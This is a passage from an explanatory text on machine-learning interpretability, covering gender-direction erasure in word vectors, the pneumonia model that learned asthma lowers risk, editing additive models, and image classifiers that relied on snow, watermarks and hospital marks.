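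### Why the neighbours stay the same

The steady benchmark scores hint at the problem because they show that most similarities between words barely changed. An invented example with three-number vectors illustrates this. The first number is a word's position along the gender direction, with positive values for female.

| Word | Before | After neutralising |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
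| receptionist | (0.6, 0.768, 0.224) | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
| engineer | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

With the gender direction removed, "nurse", "receptionist" and "engineer" no longer lean towards either gender. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" (their cosine fell only from 0.97 to 0.96) and far from "engineer" (their cosine rose from −0.36 to 0). Anyone who knows that "receptionist" used to lean female can guess that "nurse" did too.

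Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure of indirect bias would not detect this, because it is only 1.5% for "nurse" and "receptionist". The two words are close mainly because of the second number, which could stand for anything newspapers tend to write about both jobs.

In the real vectors the change is usually even smaller. If two words have a similarity of 0.5 and both lean the same way by 0.08, the average lean for occupations, neutralising lowers their similarity to 0.497.

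### Gonen and Goldberg's experiments

Gonen and Goldberg tested the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, a set that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018. GN-GloVe vectors are trained from scratch instead of edited, with an objective that pushes gender information into the last number of each vector so that users can delete that number. For both sets, Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition. They labelled the remaining words male or female by their projection on the he–she direction in vectors that had not been debiased.

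They then ran several tests to see whether the debiased vectors still revealed the old labels:

- They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters by closeness, without seeing the labels.
- They trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the old label of 4,000 others.
- They counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and compared this count with the word's old bias, for the whole vocabulary and then for occupations alone.

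| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the old labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Old labels the classifier recovered | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of neighbours with old bias, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Correlation of neighbours with old bias, occupations | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

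Guessing would get about half the labels right in the first two tests. GN-GloVe hid gender better in the clustering test but worse in the classifier test, so a single test can mislead about which method is better.

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three of the word association tests that Caliskan and colleagues had borrowed from psychology. In both sets of vectors, male and female names still differed significantly in their associations with career versus family, maths versus arts, and science versus arts, although the science result in the hard-debiased set was only just significant (p = 0.047).

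Some of the associations these tests pick up are not stereotypes. The most female words in the Google News set included "breastfeeding", "bra" and "petite", and the most male words included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". Words about babies and words about sport would form separate clusters even in unprejudiced news text. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, make a similar point about "chemist", which can look male after debiasing only because it lies near other scientific words. The 92.5% therefore probably overstates the remaining prejudice.

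Gonen and Goldberg call the closeness of words to "he" and "she", and the famous analogies, "party tricks". They worry more about software that learns from biased past decisions. For example, a CV classifier could come to favour a few male-leaning words and then other words like them, without needing the word "he". They conclude that the gender direction is a great indicator of bias but "only an indicator".

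### Erasing more than one direction

If removing one direction isn't enough, a program can look for more. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of a vector's numbers with a cut-off, to tell male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words apart. They removed the direction the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times on GloVe vectors.

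This went much further than hard debiasing. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%. The three association tests with names no longer found significant associations. Removing ten learned directions reduced the classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, but removing ten directions that people chose, using the word pairs in Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper, reduced it only to 80.7%, apparently because people cannot think of all the ways text marks gender.

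Some of the information still remained. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, recovered the labels with 85.0% accuracy. The correlation between an occupation's original bias and its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

Later work replaced the repeated removals with a single exact one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds do, with less disturbance to the other words. *LEACE* (2023) proves why one can be enough. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any of the usual (convex) measures of error, exactly when the groups have the same average vector. A linear score averaged over a group equals the score of the group's average vector, so if the averages coincide, the scores carry no usable difference. The method,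 also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − m)

Here m is the average of all vectors, W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part that varies with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Researchers also apply LEACE to the activations of language models.

This guarantee does not cover nonlinear rules, as the three invented words show. After neutralising, the two female words average (0, 0.98, 0.14) and the male word is (0, 0, 1). Removing the direction that joins these two points puts the words on a single line, with "nurse" at 0.66, "engineer" at 0.75 and "receptionist" at 0.84. Both groups average 0.75, so no cut-off separates them, but the rule "male if between 0.7 and 0.8" still gets all three right. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every such nonlinear rule without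 damaging the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

### What a linear guarantee allows

A linear classifier can also still treat men and women differently after a perfect linear erasure. *LEACE* tested this on short biographies, using a classifier that predicted each person's profession from vectors produced by BERT, an early language model. For each profession, the researchers compared the share of women whom the classifier identified correctly with the share of men. The typical gap was 0.198. Erasing gender from the vectors reduced it to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

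Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested a likely reason, which is that gender can be unrecoverable over a whole dataset but still recoverable among the nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a profession and gender are associated, no linear score that still predicts the profession can be free of gender both overall and within the profession.

Erasing gender overall can force a score to treat men and women in the same job differently. Suppose 10% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 1% of the men. A score of 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else treats men and women in the same job alike, but it averages 0.10 for women and 0.01 for men. Erasing gender overall requires those averages to be equal, so a score that still picks out nurses has to give men and women in the same job different scores.

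He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive fact was whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, against 11% of the others. After LEACE, an attacker with only the erased vectors guessed who had a tube less accurately than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so a routine check would have passed the data as safe. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors still revealed who had a tube. LEACE's guarantee also holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser, so vectors from new patients can reveal a little more.

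### From vectors to applications

People edit word vectors hoping that programs built on them will behave more fairly. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* tested this on hundreds of trained models. The researchers made vectors more or less biased by dropping sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors afterwards. They then used the vectors in programs that resolve pronouns in English and detect hate speech in English and Spanish. The vectors' scores on the word association test did not reliably rise and fall with the programs' bias. The researchers left out projection methods like hard debiasing because, after Gonen and Goldberg's results, they expected those methods to improve the scores without changing how the programs behaved.

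Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that tests of word vectors and tests of the applications that use them often measured different biases. The vector test might measure how gender is associated with maths and arts, while the pronoun test measured whether a program links "he" to the physician or the secretary. They repeated the comparison with 45 sets of vectors, taking the word lists from the application's own test data. For pronouns, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists. For hate speech, even the lists from the test data gave little or no correlation, perhaps because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

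*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) likewise found that a correlation in language models vanished when the researchers measured the two kinds of bias on different datasets. So a vector score can predict an application's behaviour if the test behind it closely resembles the application's task, but a developer who can match the two that closely could usually test the application directly.

For large language models the evidence is still mixed, as *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured bias the same way in a model and in its later tasks, and found that the model's biases can carry over. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found almost no carry-over in a test of eight recent models with Chilean surnames. When the models had to guess a person's background from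 the surname alone, seven of them rated upper-class surnames as clearly higher in status than common ones, with the largest gap, 62 points out of 100, for Gemini 3.6 Flash. When the models scored matched applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, the surname made almost no difference. Across the eight models, the strength of the association had a correlation of only 0.20 with the effect on decisions, although eight models are too few to measure this precisely.

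Katô and Miyao also found that, even with matched word lists, vectors that scored 0 for bias produced programs that did about 0.1 better, on a scale from 0 to 1, on stereotyped sentences than on sentences that reversed the stereotype. A readable direction can therefore show that a bias exists but not how far it extends, and a score of zero along it is weak evidence that the bias is gone. The experiments that exposed the leftover bias took their labels from the he–she direction, so they could not measure any stereotype that had never shown up along it.

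## The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers risk

People can read the rules of an if-then model directly, whereas researchers had to search the word vectors for a gender direction because the numbers had no labels. In the mid-1990s, a project testing machine learning in health care trained a rule-based model on the records of pneumonia patients. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, and the rule became a well-known example in arguments for readable models.

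### Sending low-risk patients home

The project's goal was to predict each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is safer for low-risk patients because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student and later a researcher at Microsoft, helped train neural networks for the project. Caruana and colleagues described this work in 2015, when they analyzed the same data with a new kind of interpretable model.

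The researchers compared models by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability, scored 0.77. On a second set, the networks led by only about 0.02. The rule learner was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules.

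### Risk after treatment

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about the asthma rule at their next meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. They explained that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The 2015 paper gives this explanation as fact, but in Caruana's account it is the doctors' judgement, and neither describes a check against records of who received which treatment.

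An invented example shows how good care can make a dangerous condition look safe. Suppose that 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and that the other 10% stay at home, where 25% die. Their overall death rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%

If 11% of all other patients die, a model trained on these records will correctly predict that asthmatics have a lower risk. But a hospital that is deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs to know the 25%. The records mix the danger of the disease with the effect of the treatment. In symbols,

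P(death | asthma) = Σₜ P(t | asthma) × P(death | asthma, t)

where t runs over the possible treatments. Training estimates the left side, and the decision depends on a single term of the right side.

The mistake improves the model's score on held-out patients, because those patients received the same care. More data may not correct it. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition. Its records can never show what happens to such patients without aspirin.

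The asthma rule is therefore harmful rather than spurious. It would hold in new patients as long as hospitals kept treating asthmatics urgently, but not once they used the rule to send asthmatics home.

### Why the team rejected the neural network

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They could have removed the asthma input, trained without asthmatic patients, or relabelled those patients as deaths, although relabelling would have treated receiving care as equivalent to dying. They still rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk without anyone noticing.

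The researchers chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it stored the pattern as a single weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

The team could also have tested the network by changing "asthma" from no to yes in every record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. The second set of patients had only 46 inputs to try. But a network can combine inputs in ways that this test misses. It might lower the risk only for young asthmatics with a normal temperature, for example, and nobody would think to check every combination. The team's caution made sense for a clinical trial, although nobody established that the networks contained other dangerous patterns.

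### Curves and heat maps

Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. It extends the ordinary additive model with a few terms that depend on two inputs at once:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability p that the patient dies, and g turns it into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 50%, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A person can plot each fᵢⱼ as a heat map, a grid whose colours show the score for each combination of the two inputs' values.

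The training procedure builds the curves from many very small decision trees. It fits a tree to one input, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the model, then fits the next tree to the remaining error using another input. Each tree uses only one input, so all the trees for age add up to a single curve for age. The procedure then searches for pairs of inputs that explain the error that is left. With 46 inputs there are 1,035 possible pairs, and the researchers kept the best ten. The full model can be drawn as 56 graphs, one for each input and each chosen pair, plus a constant.

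The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. The researchers trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also trained models with 3,956 inputs to predict hospital readmission within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
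| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia by a small margin and practically tied with boosted trees on returns. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, repeated the comparison on five random splits of the same data, and a single model's scores varied by roughly 0.005 to 0.01 between splits. The safe conclusion is that the readable model predicted no worse than the others on this problem.

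Later comparisons mostly agree that additive models can match more complex ones. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models to detect a past heart attack from 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey. The additive model scored 0.843. The others scored between 0.840 and 0.844, including boosted trees, a neural network and two large pretrained models for tables. All ten had scored about 0.89 before the researchers removed a chest scan and an earlier diagnosis of heart disease, two inputs that can result from heart trouble already having been found.

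Intensive-care records are one exception. Chang and colleagues measured 0.860 on them for a random forest and 0.834 for the explainable boosting machine, the best-known additive method, although they tested it without pairwise terms.

### What the curves showed

The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, as the rule learner had 20 years earlier. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, may get care early, and recommended further investigation before removing those terms. In a 2017 account, Caruana also listed heart disease among the conditions that the model associated with lower risk.

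The 1990s team had not recognised these other patterns, because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. But the team also had a logistic regression with a visible weight for each input. Either its weights for chest pain and lung disease did not look protective, or nobody noticed that they did. If nobody noticed, the team had a readable model and examined only the part they already suspected.

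Other curves reflected how hospitals kept records. The curve for heart rate was high for very slow and very fast pulses but uninformative between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because no patient had a recorded value in that range. About 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had considered the pulse normal or had not measured it. Similarly, patients with a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. These patterns are spurious because they would not hold at a hospital that recorded every value.

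Chang and colleagues found a similar artefact in the intensive-care records. Predicted risk dropped sharply when a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood was exactly 332. Missing measurements had been filled in with this value, the average, and staff usually skipped the measurement for healthier patients.

Reading every term in a model becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The model for hospital readmission had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed the six that added most to the score of each of three patients rather than going through them all. This explains individual predictions well, but a term that wrongly lowers a patient's risk, as asthma did, would never appear in a list of the terms that raise it most.

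### One patient's score

The model is a sum, so a person can calculate its predictions by hand. The patient and scores below are invented, but the constant is close to the log-odds of the real death rate.

| Term | With the asthma term | Asthma term set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| Age 74 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Fast breathing | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| High blood urea nitrogen | +0.20 | +0.20 |
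| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 |
| All other terms | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Total log-odds | −2.40 | −2.00 |
| Probability of death | 8.3% | 11.9% |

The probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−total)). If the hospital sent home everyone with a risk below 10%, the edit would keep this patient in hospital. A doctor who thinks asthma is dangerous could go further and set the term to +0.30, which would raise the risk to 15.4%. We cannot tell from the records which value is right, because they contain few asthmatics who went without urgent care.

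Training shifts every curve so that its average over the patients is zero. Deleting a term therefore leaves the average score unchanged.

### Right for an insurer

An insurance company that wants to know how many of its customers will die of pneumonia has no reason to make this edit. Those customers will receive the usual care, so the unedited model predicts their deaths better. In his lecture slides *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the original model correct for actuarial use. The error is using predictions of death under the usual treatment to decide whether to give that treatment.

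A reader cannot tell whether the asthma curve is a mistake without knowing what the predictions are for, because the curve is identical in the insurer's model and the hospital's. The reader also needs medical knowledge. An engineer could easily accept that high levels of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, lower the risk of death, but a kidney specialist would not.

### Curves that experts cannot settle

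Even experts sometimes can't tell whether an odd curve is wrong. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86, then falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second could come from doctors treating the very old differently, or from an accident of the model. The fall after 100 might be noise from a handful of patients, or people who live that long might be unusually healthy.

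Error bars would help separate real effects from noise, but they have taken a lot of computation because the usual method retrains the model many times on resampled data. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive a method that needs less computation and changes how training combines the trees. Error bars would still not show whether a real dip came from biology or from better care.

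Experts have to decide which patterns to change, and software now lets them make the changes without writing code. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program in which a user selects part of a curve and flattens it, smooths it or forces it to rise. Working with a physician on the pneumonia model, they removed the effect of asthma, smoothed the jump in risk at age 86, and raised the predicted risk of patients over 100 to that of slightly younger ones. The last edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The program also showed that this edit disproportionately affected women, who live longer.

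The same group edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors first waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip because the model might miss a sick child whose temperature was in that range. That choice favors false alarms over missed cases, and Wang and colleagues note that the opposite preference would make sense in prostate cancer screening.

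Users do not always agree on an edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model of loan repayment that scored applicants with almost no debt as slightly riskier. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed it anyway, one because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another participant warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

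Editing a model can also make its predictions worse. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) models where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The additive model learned that very shallow groundwater makes sliding less likely, which contradicts physics. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and only two of those slid, perhaps because of soil types the data did not include. After the researchers redrew the implausible curves, AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80.

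The loss of accuracy matters more here than it would for pneumonia, because the ground is not treated before an earthquake and the test sites therefore show the outcome that the model should predict. The edited model follows physics more closely but predicts less accurately which sites slid. An alternative is to build expert knowledge into training. For example, *ParamBoost* (2026) forces a model of travel choices to treat a longer cycling trip as less attractive, and reports that a full set of such constraints reduced the model's performance only slightly.

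### Equally accurate models with different curves

When inputs are correlated, the data often do not determine a model's curves, contrary to what the argument for reading them assumes. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) gives the example of house prices, where houses with more rooms tend to have more bedrooms. A model's curves can attribute the price to rooms, bedrooms or some mixture, with almost the same predictions.

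Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, put this in a formula. Suppose that some function of one input, h₁(x₁), is nearly equal to a function of another, h₂(x₂), throughout the data. Then for any number Δ,

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + Δ·h₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − Δ·h₂(x₂)]

Two models can make nearly the same predictions even though their curves look very different. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a model that adds 0.3 for each unit of x₁ makes the same predictions as one that adds 1.0 for each unit of x₁ and subtracts 0.7 for each unit of x₂. A reader of the second model would conclude that x₂ lowers risk.

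Chang and colleagues found such disagreements in real data when they trained several kinds of additive model on records of defendants in Florida to predict who would be arrested again. A model that chose the single most useful input at each training step showed no effect of race, while a model made of smooth curves showed a strong one. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.745 and 0.743. The first model may still have been racially biased, since it could have relied on proxies for race.

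On the pneumonia data, the smooth-curve method scored 0.852 and a method that prefers flat curves with occasional jumps scored 0.853. To see which methods draw the right curves, Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' inputs and generated artificial outcomes from known curves. They recorded each method's worst result across five kinds of curve, on a scale where 0 is the worst method tested and 100 the best. The smooth-curve method got 3.6 and the jump method 64.4, a difference that test accuracy had barely reflected.

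Chang and colleagues recommend methods that build curves from trees and spread influence over many inputs, because these make it easier to notice a bias. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several equally accurate models instead of one. If asthma looks protective in all of them, the pattern probably comes from the data, but if it does so in only some, the choice of method may have produced it. Zhang and colleagues also urge caution about calling additive models suitable for safety-critical uses.

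### Deleting a term and deleting an input

The obvious way to stop a model from using asthma is to delete the column from the data and train again. But other inputs can then act as proxies for it. Suppose that a model gives asthma a score of −0.40 and wheezing a score of +0.10, and that half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, against 10% of the others. Without the asthma column, wheezing has to stand in for it, and its new score is roughly

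0.10 − 0.40 × (0.5 − 0.1) = −0.06

Without asthma as an input, wheezing looks slightly protective. The dangerous pattern is weaker, but it is harder to recognise and affects wheezing patients who don't have asthma. Caruana therefore advises developers to leave suspect inputs in, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and edit the terms afterwards. If the asthma term is set to zero after training, wheezing keeps its score of +0.10.

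Editing a model after training can correct an effect only to the extent that training put it in the curve being edited. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested this on their heart-attack model, which at a single cut-off detected a smaller share of women's heart attacks than of men's, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Setting every term that involved sex to zero left a gap of 4.3 points. They conclude that proxies account for most of the disparity, but by these figures the sex terms accounted for about two-thirds of it. Adding a separate constant for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 point, but using a different cut-off for each sex did about as well and also works on black-box models.

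### Software that looks for odd curves

Looking through dozens of curves is slow, and language models can do some of it. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) converted the curves of a pneumonia model to text and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time. GPT-4 pointed out that the predicted risk fell at high levels of creatinine, although high levels usually mean worse health. It suggested that either the data included too few such patients or they had received more intensive treatment. A clinician judged the answer accurate and potentially useful. In simpler tests, GPT-4 found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves.

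More recent language models can find similar errors without seeing any curves. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained additive models, logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks on the records of a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra could only submit made-up patients and see the predicted risks, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. In eight copies, the flaw reversed a known risk factor. For example, drowsiness after a stroke seemed to improve a patient's chances. GPT-6 Astra found seven of those eight flaws, while a short program with a list of known risk factors found all of them.

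These results weaken the claim that only a readable model could have exposed the asthma rule. Querying a black box about one input at a time would probably have been enough if someone knew which direction of effect to expect. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because the instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra also reported many small irregularities, averaging 22.5 problems per attempt on the additive models and 1.5 on the logistic regressions, so someone would still have to separate the serious problems from the trivial ones. Only 11% of the 601 unexpected relationships it reported from the models without planted flaws held in patients who joined the trial later.

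Language models can find flaws in some neural networks by reading their weights. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans, along with the four rules the networks should follow. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, typically by changing three numbers. These networks had at most 4,801 parameters, and the model was less reliable at recognising a sound network. Running the networks on test requests and comparing their answers with the written rules detected every flaw. Doctors have no equivalent set of correct answers for pneumonia, because patient records don't show how the asthmatics in intensive care would have fared at home.

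## Image classifiers that relied on snow, watermarks and hospital tags

Doctors could question the asthma curve in the pneumonia model because its input had a name. An image classifier's input is hundreds of thousands of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. No pixel means anything by itself, so a curve for each one would not help a reader. People have mostly used post hoc explanations to find out what image classifiers rely on. Supporters of these methods often cite a wolf detector that relied on snow, a horse classifier that relied on a watermark, and X-ray models that relied on marks left by the hospital. Only in the horse classifier did an explanation reveal a flaw that nobody had planted or suspected.

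### LIME and the wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model that imitates the classifier only for inputs similar to the one in question. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
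2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to a class, such as "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the patches to the recorded probabilities, using only a few patches (ten, for example).
6. Highlight the patches that raise the probability most.

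The fifth step chooses the patch weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − w · z′)², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain. D is the distance between the copy and the original image x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose an image has only two patches, an animal and some snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 for the whole image, 0.85 with the animal greyed out, 0.20 with the snow greyed out and 0.15 with both greyed out. The formula 0.15 + 0.05 × animal + 0.70 × snow, where each variable is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is greyed out, reproduces all four probabilities, so LIME would highlight the snow. Highlighting patches can't explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", an example from Ribeiro and colleagues,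 because the tint covers every patch.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

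Twelve students had therefore guessed the role of snow from the predictions alone. No comparison group looked at the images a second time without explanations, so some of the gain may come from the second look. The experiment supports the modest claim that explanations can make a suspicious pattern obvious to trained people. Later papers sometimes describe it as a discovery. For example, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) write in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that LIME showed that Inception, an image network from Google, relied on snow. But the wolf detector was a small model that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained on the output of one of Inception's early layers.

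Ribeiro and colleagues give a better example from text, a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, against 69.0% for a version trained without many of the misleading words. On the held-out messages, the flawed version had scored higher, with 94.0% against 88.6%.

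Crowd-workers with no training in machine learning generally picked the better classifier after seeing explanations. Others improved the flawed one by marking words to delete, and three rounds of this took about 11 minutes. This is easy with words because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and a programmer can drop it from the input. Snow can't be dropped the same way because it is not a separate input.

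### The watermark on the horse photographs

A heat map colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, made theirs with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the output score and works backwards through the model, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

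R_i = Σⱼ (z_ij / Σₖ z_kj) × R_j

R_j is the share of unit j, and z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a share of 0.8 and two earlier units contributed 3 and 1 to it, those units receive shares of 0.6 and 0.2. At the end, the shares of all the pixels add up to the original score. Other heat maps instead use the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output.

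Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well on test images. Heat maps for one, a deep neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. Heat maps for the other, based on an older technique called Fisher vectors, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. The photographs came from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures in particular often had a copyright watermark.

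The researchers confirmed the flaw by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". Many researchers now call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was responding to cues from the people watching.

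Inspecting heat maps one by one is slow, and people overlook things. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore wrote a program that groups similar heat maps, so a person can look at a few typical examples. For horses it found four groups: a horse and rider, the tag on upright photographs, the tag on wide ones, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

The program also exposed a flaw in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so software fills in the edges of the others. For aeroplanes this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise them. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

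### Hospital marks on X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but 0.815 on images from a third.

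The hospital system alone predicted pneumonia fairly well. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every image from the National Institutes of Health gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of images. Heat maps showed that the corners of the images, including a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, strongly influenced its predictions.

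In this case the researchers discovered the problem by testing the model at another hospital. Heat maps later helped explain how a network could tell the hospitals apart. The maps came from the network that identified the hospital, so they show that the clue was available but not how much the pneumonia network used it. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, and a recent review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, still lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the shortcuts of medical models.

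### A test with an unknown flaw

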